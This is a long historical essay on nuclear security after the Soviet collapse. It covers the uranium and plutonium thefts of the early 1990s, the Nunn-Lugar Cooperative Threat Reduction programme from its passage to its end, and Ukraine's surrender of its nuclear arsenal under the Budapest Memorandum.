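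Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, from May to September 1992. He was an engineer there, and his duties included weighing, recording and handing out the uranium, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. He described the theft in a 1996 American television interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. The plant allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3% of the uranium, so a careful worker who lost less could keep the difference. Smirnov pocketed vials of about 60 grams while colleagues were out smoking, carried them home through a gate with no detectors, and emptied them into a jar on his balcony. He hoped to make about $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove.

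Police arrested Smirnov that October at Podolsk station, where by his account he happened to be standing with neighbours who had stolen some batteries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, instead states that the police suspected him of stealing equipment. The police were not looking for uranium in either account, and the plant had not noticed that any was missing. Smirnov said the plant did not know what to do with the recovered uranium because it could not add the material back to its totals.

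The two thefts near Murmansk involved fuel for naval reactors. In July 1993, two sailors, one of them a guard, took fuel rods from the store at Andreyeva Guba. Security officers noticed the loss and arrested them before the uranium had left the area. A missing rod is easier to notice than a few grams of missing powder, but only if somebody checks. In November, a thief got into the Sevmorput shipyard through a hole in the fence and sawed through a padlock. Mikhail Kulik, who led the investigation, said that potatoes were probably better guarded. The thief and his accomplices, who included naval officers, hid the uranium in a garage for months while they looked for a buyer. The police learned of the theft in June 1994, after one suspect's brother asked a colleague to help find a customer.

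In Munich, undercover German agents posed as buyers and offered $260 million for 4 kg of plutonium, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*. On 10 August 1994, police met a flight from Moscow and seized 363 grams in a suitcase. They arrested a Colombian and two Spaniards, and Russia later arrested several accomplices. The plutonium probably came from a reactor institute at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. Russian officials complained that Western agents were creating the market they claimed to be fighting, and an offer of that size may indeed have prompted the theft. But the case also showed that people could steal plutonium from an institute for money and carry it onto a passenger flight.

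In December 1994, an anonymous caller led Prague police to a parked car containing 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to 87.7%. The smugglers, who included a former worker at a Russian nuclear institute, had brought it by train and hidden it for about six months. German police had seized less than a gram of uranium with the same enrichment at Landshut that June, and Czech police found more small amounts in 1995. GAO linked all of these seizures to one source, again probably Obninsk. The small amounts were presumably samples meant to attract buyers, and the Prague uranium may itself have been part of a larger quantity.

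The uranium from all these cases totalled 10.5 kg, and the 4.5 kg from Sevmorput was so weakly enriched that a bomb would have needed hundreds of kilograms of it. *Avoiding Nuclear Anarchy* (Cote, Allison and colleagues, 1996) describes a hypothetical terrorist bomb made with 100 pounds (45 kg) of uranium. At his pace, Smirnov would have needed about a decade to collect that much, but ten thieves like him could have done it in a year if somebody had organised them.

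Of the ten incidents Potter and Sokova list, only the one at Andreyeva Guba was clearly discovered because someone noticed missing material. Most of the others were discovered through stings, tips or luck, often because the thief was trying to sell the material. A thief who found a real buyer, or who waited, was much less likely to appear on the list.

### The warnings and what happened

The two best-known warnings came from the same Harvard research centre. One of them, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), was written in November 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, and was mostly about command of the weapons. Arms Control Today's *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union* noted that the Soviet control system had worked since 1949 without a major incident. But *Soviet Nuclear Fission* argued that the system's designers had prepared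 for madness, terrorism and perhaps a small mutiny, and could hardly have prepared for revolution and secession. The good record was therefore a poor guide to what would happen next.

Some conservatives thought politicians were exploiting such fears. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, accused Bush and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, of using them to justify propping up the central government in Moscow. The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* dismissed warnings from Soviet leaders as an attempt to get Western money. Gorbachev did want the money, but the danger could still be real. Both articles granted some grounds for concern.

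By 1996 the concern had shifted from command of the weapons to the security of nuclear material. Cote and colleagues warned that poorly guarded warheads, and hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium, could soon leak onto a vast black market. In *Russia's Loose Nukes a Serious Threat to US*, published that April, Allison (1996) urged immediate action and wrote of a nuclear terrorist attack coming "this year, or next year, or the year after".

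No such attack ever came. Nobody is known to have launched a missile without authority or stolen a warhead. In 1997, Alexander Lebed, a general who had briefly been President Yeltsin's security adviser, alleged that dozens of suitcase-sized bombs were missing, but the Russian government denied it and none has turned up. Some specialists looked for work abroad, and in late 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile designers at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea, but no mass departure followed. Thieves did take nuclear material, as feared, but the known amounts were small, and the people known to be trading it were mainly amateurs and undercover police.

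In June 1995, Russian agents in Moscow arrested three people who were trying to sell 1.7 kg of highly enriched uranium. Potter and Sokova found no confirmed case for about three years after that. Ewell's two hopeful explanations for the lull were better security, paid for largely by the United States, and greater awareness of the danger. She also listed four reasons why smuggling might be continuing undetected: governments shared little information, smugglers had become more skilful, thieves were holding material they had stolen earlier, and Western agencies had grown wary of stings after the row over the one in Munich.

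Her examples make the more pessimistic interpretation plausible. At the Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals, a factory director exported radioactive iridium on false customs papers for at least two years. He was caught only because one shipment went through St Petersburg, where the inspectors were more experienced. Iridium can't be used to make a bomb, but uranium would have been harder to detect. In Lithuania, thieves took a 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina power station in 1992, and police were still recovering pieces of it in 1997.

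The records can also overstate how much was stolen. Potter and Sokova describe newspapers that reported harmless uranium as weapons-grade, and some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered a case in St Petersburg. Totals vary widely as a result. The IAEA's confirmed seizures from 1993 to 2001 total 8.73 kg, while a Stanford University database lists over 40 kg. Potter and Sokova's total is similar to Stanford's, but it includes 18.5 kg from a failed theft in 1998. It also includes about 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium, still unaccounted for, that disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia, sometime between 1992 and 1997.

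The best evidence that the risk of warhead theft was modest is the way the army guarded the warheads. The absence of a known theft is weaker evidence than it seems. Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms control specialist, told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that she could not guarantee the safety of every warhead, because "I can't prove a negative". Even proof that nobody stole one would be only weak evidence of how likely a theft had been. If one analyst in 1991 had put the chance of a warhead theft over the next five years at 20% and another had put it at 1%, someone who initially found the two equally credible should, after five years without a theft, favour the second by only about 55 to 45. If a theft had only an even chance of becoming known, five years without a known theft would move the odds to just 53 to 47.

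## 1991 to 2015: how the Nunn-Lugar programme worked and ended

Moscow could not afford to guard and dismantle all its weapons. In November 1991, two weeks after a larger proposal had failed, the US Congress voted to help pay for the work. The Nunn-Lugar programme took its name from the two senators who sponsored it and was later officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction. It operated in Russia for more than twenty years.

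### How the law passed

At the end of August 1991, days after the coup, Representative Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed taking $1 billion from the US defence budget to send the Soviet Union food and medicine. He told reporters that the old threat had been a deliberate attack and that the bigger one was now "chaos in a nation with 30,000 nuclear weapons" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*). The Pentagon objected at once. Sam Nunn, Aspin's counterpart in the Senate, joined him and added help with dismantling weapons to the proposal. In early November they wrote the plan into the annual defence bill.

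The $1 billion Soviet aid plan lasted about a week. The American economy was weak, and Harris Wofford had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by campaigning on needs at home. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, warned that his party would vote against the whole defence bill. President Bush said only that he had "no objection" to the aid. Nunn withdrew the plan on 13 November and complained of his colleagues' "shortsightedness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*.

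Nunn then found a Republican partner, Richard Lugar, and separated the weapons funding from the food aid. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the programme, describes a breakfast at which Ashton Carter, a physicist who had co-written the study *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, briefed about twenty senators. Carter told them that a Soviet break-up would be the greatest proliferation problem since the start of the atomic age, and recommended paying for the transport, storage and disassembly of warheads. Nunn later called the briefing the main conceptual foundation of the law. The Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, had funded the study, and its president attended the senators' first strategy meeting, according to the National Security Archive. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* finds that the research did much to convince senators that the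 problem was urgent, but leaves open how much it influenced the details of the law.

The Soviet government also helped. A deputy minister for atomic energy brought a group of scientists to Washington to ask for money and technical advice, and Senator Ted Stevens told the Senate that they had made a very compelling case. Robert Byrd, who had voted against most foreign aid for years, wanted his voters in West Virginia to know that this was not foreign aid, and Nunn agreed. The Congressional Record printed their exchange in *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991).

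The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that on 25 November the Senate approved up to $500 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, by 86 votes to 8, and $200 million to airlift food and medicine, by 87 to 7. The final law, which Bush signed on 12 December, reduced the weapons funding to $400 million. Instead of providing new money, it allowed the president to move that amount from the Pentagon's existing accounts, but did not require him to. The sum was easy for senators to approve because it was only about one dollar in every 700 of the defence budget, but Pentagon officials had to take it from their own operations.

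### From certificate to scrap metal

Before any money could go to a country, the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) required the president to certify that its government was committed to six things:

- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
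- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping Americans verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

Presidents had wide discretion because certifying a commitment is much easier than certifying a result. Russia kept its certificate through the first war in Chechnya. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration refused to renew it because of doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver.

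The elder Bush and Yeltsin then signed a framework treaty, known as the umbrella agreement, on 17 June 1992. Russia agreed not to tax American aid, not to claim damages if something went wrong, and not to pass the equipment to anyone else without permission. American officials could examine how Russians used the equipment, on site "if possible". Each project also needed its own agreement between the Pentagon and a Russian ministry. The Pentagon gave Congress fifteen days' notice before committing money, and hired contractors. The law required it to use American technology and technicians where it could, so Russia mostly received services and equipment such as cranes, metal cutters, railcars and storage containers.

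The last step relied on START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991. START limited each side's weapons and prescribed how to destroy a weapon so that it no longer counted toward the limits. A crew might blow up a missile silo and leave the hole open long enough for satellites to photograph it. The two sides were therefore already checking most of the results that the United States was paying for.

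The programme was a cheap way for Washington to remove missiles aimed at American cities, and much of the money went to American companies. Russia had promised the cuts under START in exchange for American ones, and its old missiles and submarines were expensive and dangerous to keep. Russian generals could accept the equipment as help in carrying out a treaty between equals.

The design also limited the commitment problem. The Americans supplied tools for one job, the Russians did it, and both sides could see the result before starting another. Neither had to rely on a promise about what the other would do in ten years, and either could stop without losing much.

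### Why so little moved at first

In July 1992, William Moon, a junior Pentagon official, took charge of delivering 75 sets of armoured blankets to Russia to protect warheads in transit. According to Harahan, Moon booked his own commercial flight and hotel, and persuaded someone at the American embassy to come to the airport and interpret. That delivery and one earlier shipment were the only Nunn-Lugar aid to reach Russia that year. By contrast, Provide Hope, an American relief operation, had delivered 2,500 tonnes of food and medicine to eleven former Soviet republics in February alone.

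GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* reported in July 1992 that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project, so money was not the obstacle. Food was also much simpler to give, because it could be delivered without anyone seeing inside a secret plant. Victor Mikhailov, who ran Russia's atomic energy ministry, and Russian defence officials told American negotiators that they needed no help and that no American could enter a weapons storage site in any case.

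The Pentagon was half-hearted as well. In the programme's first months, the Pentagon had nobody carrying out the projects full time, and it left Nunn-Lugar out of its next budget request. Congress nevertheless doubled the funding ceiling to $800 million for 1992 and 1993 combined. From 1994 the programme had its own budget line, so it no longer had to compete with the Pentagon's other operations for every dollar. By 2012 the Pentagon's part of the work had cost somewhat more than $8 billion.

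Taxes and liability caused disputes for twenty years. The Russian parliament never ratified the umbrella agreement, which the two governments extended in 1999 and 2006. Local officials sometimes tried to charge duty on American equipment. Russian lawyers objected that the liability clause protected American contractors even if they caused damage on purpose. The American side insisted on the clause because few companies would handle missile fuel or plutonium in Russia without it.

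Secrecy also made waste more likely. American contractors built a plant in Siberia for about $95 million to dispose of liquid missile fuel. In 2002 Russian officials told them there was no fuel to dispose of, because Russia had used it to launch satellites. The Pentagon's auditors blamed their own side for relying on Russian assurances instead of securing a binding commitment.

### Guarding uranium and plutonium

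Missiles were easier to deal with than poorly secured nuclear material, some of which was stolen between 1992 and 1994. A destroyed missile needs no further attention, but uranium in a laboratory needs guards, working alarms and an accurate inventory for as long as it stays there.

The US Energy Department did most of this work. From 1994, scientists from American weapons laboratories worked directly with Russian counterparts, some of whom they already knew from joint experiments. They put up fences and cameras, fitted radiation detectors at the gates, and replaced handwritten ledgers with measurements and computer records. GAO found that by early 2001 new systems were wholly or partly in place for 192 of the 603 tonnes of material it considered at risk in Russia. Much of the rest was in weapons plants that Russia would not let Americans enter.

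American-funded improvements can hardly have been the main cause of the lull in known thefts after June 1995, because they covered only a small part of the material when the lull began.

The work sped up in the following decade. After the attacks of September 2001, Russian generals asked for help moving warheads by rail and protecting their storage sites. In February 2005 Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed on a timetable for the remaining sites, and most of the planned improvements were finished by the end of 2008. According to GAO, the United States spent about $2.2 billion from 1993 to 2006 on securing warheads and nuclear material in Russia and elsewhere.

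The Pentagon's largest project of this kind was a fortified warehouse at the Mayak complex for plutonium from dismantled warheads. Russian engineers had told the Americans in January 1992 that a lack of storage was the main bottleneck in dismantling. The building was not ready until late 2003 and cost the United States over $300 million. Russia began to fill it in 2006, while the two governments were still arguing about how Americans could confirm that the contents came from weapons.

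### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan provided a quicker solution. In 1993 its government told American diplomats that a metal plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the east of the country, had about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet programme to make submarine fuel. Little more than a padlock protected it. Most of it was about 90% uranium-235, so by the IAEA's measure it was enough for more than twenty bombs. It weighed over fifty times as much as the uranium in the five best-documented thefts combined.

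The Kazakh government wanted to get rid of the uranium, and Moscow did not object to the United States taking it. In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans arrived in secret. They worked twelve-hour days for about a month to pack the uranium into roughly 450 steel drums. In late November military transport aircraft flew it to the United States, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan received about $25 million in money and goods.

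Project Sapphire worked quickly because Kazakhstan was willing to give up the uranium and the quantity was small enough to fly out. Once it was gone, nobody had to guard it there. Russia would never have accepted the removal of its own weapons material, which it regarded as a national asset, but it did agree to sell some.

### Uranium for power stations

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in the *New York Times* that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and burn it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons over twenty years, and an American company would buy the diluted uranium.

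Uranium from warheads was about 90% uranium-235, but power stations need only about 4% to 5%. To dilute it, Russian plants turned the metal into a gas and blended it with uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235, so each tonne from warheads became about 29 tonnes of reactor fuel. Turning that fuel back into bomb material would take an enrichment plant, which a thief would not have.

The last of the 500 tonnes left Russia in late 2013. Podvig estimates that this was two-fifths of all the highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union had made, and the governments counted it as equivalent to 20,000 warheads. Fuel made from it generated about a tenth of American electricity during those years. Russia earned about $17 billion, roughly twice what the Pentagon spent on Nunn-Lugar.

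Because American power companies paid for the fuel, Congress did not have to vote for the money each year. But the arrangement nearly broke down in the late 1990s. In 1998 the US government privatised the company that bought the Russian uranium. That company also sold fuel it enriched itself, so it was competing with its own supplier. When the price of natural uranium fell, the two sides quarrelled about payment, and Congress had to spend $325 million to keep deliveries going. Still, the purchase outlasted several bad periods in US-Russian relations and was completed in full. Both sides earned money from it, and Russia took part as a seller, without the indignity of accepting aid.

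### Grants for weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in March 1994, two years after the United States, Russia and Germany proposed it. The Russian parliament had been slow to approve it. The United States initially pledged $25 million, and the European Union and Japan also contributed. A second centre, in Kyiv, soon followed. Scientists who had worked on weapons proposed civilian projects, and the donors chose which to fund. The centre paid participants directly and free of tax, so their institutes could not keep the money.

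The centre distributed more than $800 million during its years in Moscow. The *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, from Senator Lugar's office, credits such centres with engaging 58,000 former weapons scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) puts the number who received civilian employment at more than 22,000. Both numbers are far above the CIA's 1992 estimate of 2,000 people who knew nuclear weapon design in detail. They include specialists in missiles, chemistry and biology, and many people with less dangerous knowledge. Many recipients also kept their old jobs and did the grant work part time, so the money helped to keep weapons institutes open.

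Some direct evidence suggests that the grants helped. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. Scientists good enough to win a grant may have had better prospects at home anyway, which would explain part of the difference.

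### Counting the results

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that runs the programme, published a scorecard that it updated over time. The table shows the final update, dated 31 May 2013, as reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Item | Existing in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
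| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The programme had also paid for 616 trainloads of warheads to safer storage or dismantlement, and for better security at 24 warhead storage sites.

The warhead figure is the best known and the easiest to misread, because a deactivated warhead has been permanently removed from its missile, submarine or bomber but not necessarily dismantled. Russian plants did the dismantling with no Americans present, and no American agency could say how many of the 7,616 still existed. The counts of missiles, silos and submarines are more reliable because START inspectors could check them. The scorecard also omits tactical warheads.

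According to figures Harahan reproduces, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus together had about 3,300 strategic warheads in January 1992, so they could account for over two-fifths of the total. Kazakhstan was free of nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*.

### Whether Russia would have done it anyway

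In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called on Congress to end the programme. It argued that the programme had achieved little and had spent money on side issues such as converting arms factories and housing retired officers. It also argued that the programme had relieved pressure on the Russian army's budget, freeing money for modern weapons and the war in Chechnya.

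Cato's complaint about results was fair at the time, but later results weakened it. By the end of 1996 three of the four nuclear successor states had no nuclear weapons, and most of the scrapping in Russia happened after that.

The complaint that American money freed Russian money for other uses is harder to answer, because it depends on whether Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work. The complaint is strongest for housing, since Russian law entitled retiring officers to a flat and the army owed thousands of flats. Congress soon stopped funding this housing.

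Nunn-Lugar normally paid to scrap only submarines that carried long-range missiles, because START counted them. Russia had to deal with its other retired nuclear submarines by itself, and in the early 2000s dozens were still rusting at their piers with fuel on board. Work on them sped up after 2002, when other rich countries began to pay. Without American money, Russia would probably have left much of the Nunn-Lugar work undone too, at least in the 1990s, so the aid freed little money for the war in Chechnya.

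The evidence on warheads supports the sceptics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*, Carter estimated in November 1991 that the Soviets could dismantle 2,000 a year without American help, a pace he considered far too slow. Three years later, with American help, Russia was reportedly dismantling about 1,500 a year. American blankets and railcars may have made transport to the plant safer, but there is no sign that they sped up dismantling.

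Russia's need for the money also shrank. The United States spent about $1 billion on a plant at Shchuchye, in western Siberia, to destroy chemical weapons. American help with this work ended in 2013, but Russia continued at its own expense and announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stockpile. It also kept scrapping missiles under a later treaty.

### How it ended

By 2012 high oil prices had filled the Russian treasury. That October Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement, which was due to expire the following June, because the American proposal was "not consistent with our ideas" about how to cooperate. Russian officials said they could now pay for the work, and they objected to the old terms on liability and to giving Americans access to secret sites. President Obama replied that the agreement could be updated.

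The two governments signed a narrower arrangement three days before the old one expired. Work on securing nuclear material would continue, but joint work on missiles, bombers and chemical weapons would stop. The Americans also lost much of their protection against claims for damages. Russia was also leaving the Moscow science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

The conflict over Ukraine ended what remained of the programme. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Obama administration suspended much of its nuclear cooperation with Moscow, and that December Congress restricted further spending on nuclear security in Russia. The same month, Russian officials told American visitors that from January 2015 they would refuse nearly all American help with guarding nuclear material in Russia. They gave the same reason as in 2012, that Russia could look after its own sites. Michael Krepon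 of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, blamed both governments, writing in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P* that Russia was "no longer a supplicant" and that Congress no longer felt generous.

The terms had suited Russia when it had no money and no alternative, and American officials had done little to change them as it recovered. The missiles and submarines remained destroyed after the agreement lapsed, but the fences, cameras and inventories needed continuing maintenance, and American experts could no longer check whether it was being done. For a time, Russia and the United States still cooperated elsewhere, removing highly enriched uranium from Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Georgia.

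The U.S. Congress had let the programme work outside the former Soviet Union since 2004, starting with chemical weapons in Albania. In December 2014 it repealed most of the original act and, in the same law, gave the programme a new legal basis with worldwide scope. By 2022 the programme was active in more than 30 countries, mainly helping them protect laboratories that handle dangerous germs and catch smugglers at their borders. Russia has accused Ukraine of using such laboratories to develop biological weapons with American support, a charge the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as disinformation.

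The programme still exists in 2026. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, lists it as a separate category of spending in its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. The agency that runs it still does the same kind of work. In August 2026 NNSA (2026), the nuclear security branch of the Energy Department, announced that it and that agency had removed a highly radioactive cobalt source from a site in Guatemala. Cobalt-60 can contaminate a city block but can't make a nuclear explosion.

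## 1991 to 1996: Ukraine gives up the weapons on its soil

The United States could pay to scrap the missiles in Ukraine only after Ukraine agreed to give them up, which took about three years of bargaining. Washington wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power among the Soviet successor states. Belarus, with 81 single-warhead missiles, and Kazakhstan, with 104 large ones carrying ten warheads each, gave theirs up fairly readily. Ukraine had the worst relations with Russia of the three, and Mariana Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the fullest history of the episode, that each republic's willingness to disarm depended a great deal on how well it got on with Russia.

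### What Ukraine held and what it controlled

The arsenal in Ukraine was the third-largest in the world. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017) lists 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten, or 1,240 warheads on long-range missiles. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) counts about 670 more for the long-range bombers, for a strategic total of about 1,900. Another 2,883 warheads were tactical, and the army had moved those to Russia by May 1992.

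Ukraine could not launch the missiles. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to decide together, over a special telephone line, on any nuclear strike. But only President Yeltsin and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces, had authority to order a launch, and Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the telephone call in an emergency.

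Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of the firm that designed the missiles' guidance systems told him that engineers could not install a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. Kravchuk instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine, who was to ignore any order from Moscow that came without it. This veto depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty and was never tested in a crisis.

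Ukraine had more control over the warheads themselves. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow commanded the three central warhead stores in Ukraine. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who had worked on the negotiations, disagreed in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on the book. Ukrainian officials had told American diplomats in 1993 that Ukrainian soldiers ran the stores, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer. Budjeryn accepted the correction. She had since read a Ukrainian missile general's memoir, which dates the transfer of the stores to 1992.

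Whether Ukraine could also have gained the ability to launch the weapons is still disputed. In mid-1993, Blair thought Ukraine might have a credible deterrent within several months if it bypassed the Russian locks and programmed new targets, and if Russia did not interfere. Ukrainian firms had built the SS-24s and knew them well. *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, an article based on American, British and German archives, rejects the common view that Ukraine was technically incapable of operating the weapons.

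Maintaining the weapons would have been harder. Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads and the SS-19 missiles, which used toxic and corrosive fuel. It mined uranium but could neither enrich it nor produce plutonium for new warheads. Ukrainian scientists concluded in 1993 that they could start enriching uranium in five to seven years, according to War on the Rocks. Kyiv could probably have put together a crude deterrent quite quickly if Russia had let it, but Russia had strong reasons not to.

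### From renunciation to a price

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had renounced nuclear weapons in July 1990, before independence. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The diplomat who drafted the renunciation also thought Ukraine could not be fully independent while Moscow controlled missiles on its soil. In December 1991 Kravchuk agreed that the strategic weapons would be gone by the end of 1994.

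Quarrels with Russia then made Ukraine more demanding. Both countries claimed the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which was based in Crimea. The peninsula had an ethnic Russian majority, and the Soviet government had transferred it from Russia to Ukraine in 1954. In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, a liberal ally of Yeltsin, suggested that the Russian parliament reconsider the transfer to pressure Ukraine over the fleet. Kravchuk paused the withdrawal of tactical warheads during the dispute, and in April the Rada demanded security guarantees for the first time. In May the Russian parliament declared the transfer illegal.

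Ukrainian officials also began to call their country the rightful owner of the weapons. Many in Moscow and Washington took this as a bid to keep them. Sinovets and Budjeryn studied Ukrainian and American archives and found very little interest in deterrence. To Kravchuk and his foreign ministry, ownership meant that Ukraine could ask for guarantees and for payment for the uranium in the warheads. Some members of the Rada wanted more, including keeping the SS-24s with conventional warheads.

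### Lisbon, Moscow and Budapest

On 23 May 1992, in the Lisbon Protocol, the United States accepted Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as parties to START in place of the Soviet Union. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only five nuclear powers, as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, did not ratify START until November 1993, and it attached so many conditions that the United States and Russia refused to accept the ratification.

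By then the Americans had joined the talks, which had been mainly between Russia and Ukraine. The three presidents signed a Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million, which it would deduct from its later payments for Russian warhead uranium, and promised Ukraine Nunn-Lugar money to scrap the missiles, silos and bombers. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) also lists the cancellation of oil and gas debts among Ukraine's gains.

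This part of the bargain needed little outside enforcement, because Ukraine could stop sending warheads if the reactor fuel stopped arriving. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996. After that, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold if the promises about its security were broken.

The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister signed those promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the NPT. In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States undertook to:

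- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power
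- consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments

In each of the first five commitments, the signatories only "reaffirm" promises similar to ones they had already made in the UN Charter, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, or to non-nuclear members of the NPT in general. The main addition was the promise to consult. If Russia invaded without using nuclear weapons, Britain and the United States were obliged only to consult with Ukraine, and Russia could veto anything proposed in the Security Council.

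### Why the Americans would not say "guarantee"

Ukraine had asked for legally binding guarantees. As Pifer explains in *The Trilateral Process* (2011), American officials reserved the word "guarantee" for commitments like those to NATO allies, which could mean going to war. Neither President Bush nor President Clinton would offer Ukraine such a commitment, and neither wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval. State Department lawyers therefore reviewed the wording to keep the commitments political rather than legally binding. Ukraine got less than France had in 1919, when the United States at least promised a guarantee.

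Yeltsin was less careful to distinguish guarantees from assurances. In letters published by the National Security Archive (2021), he told Clinton he was ready to sign a document on security guarantees for Ukraine, and Clinton wrote back about assurances. Yeltsin's offer committed Russia to little, because Russia was the country Ukraine feared, and a Russian guarantee against Russian attack adds nothing to a promise not to attack.

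The memorandum's Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees", and those versions are as valid as the English one. Pifer writes that American negotiators had stated for the record in January 1994 that they understood these words to mean "assurances". Ukrainian diplomats therefore knew that the United States was offering only assurances, but Ukrainians who read the text in their own language could easily expect more.

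In March 2014, as Russian troops took over Crimea, American and Ukrainian officials met to consult about the memorandum, but Russia refused to attend. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, pointed out that the memorandum was a political document with no enforcement mechanism. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations as an international agreement that October, but registration did not create a way to enforce it.

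### The case for keeping the weapons

In the summer of 1993, while Ukraine was still undecided about giving up the weapons, *Foreign Affairs* published two articles on the question. *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (Mearsheimer 1993) argued that the United States should quietly help Ukraine become a nuclear power. Mearsheimer reasoned that Ukraine could not defend itself with conventional forces against Russia, which had about three times its population and industrial output, and that no Western state would give it a meaningful security guarantee, so nuclear weapons were its only remaining option.

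Mearsheimer used a worst-case calculation to answer the objection that Russia could destroy the Ukrainian force in a surprise attack. If Russia destroyed every bomber and 90% of the missiles, 18 missiles with 128 warheads would survive. Even if only a tenth of those warheads got through, they could hit 13 Russian cities. The calculation is correct if Ukraine could fire the surviving missiles, but in 1993 it couldn't fire any. Mearsheimer acknowledged that Russia would consider attacking before the force was ready, but he expected the risk of even a few nuclear explosions in Russia to deter it.

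Steven Miller, a Harvard specialist on nuclear weapons, replied in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He granted that the arguments for a deterrent were not "trivial or easily dismissable", but he thought the weapons were more likely to provoke Russia than to calm it. He also thought that the period before Ukraine had a reliable force would be especially dangerous, and that keeping the weapons would damage the NPT and Ukraine's relations with the West.

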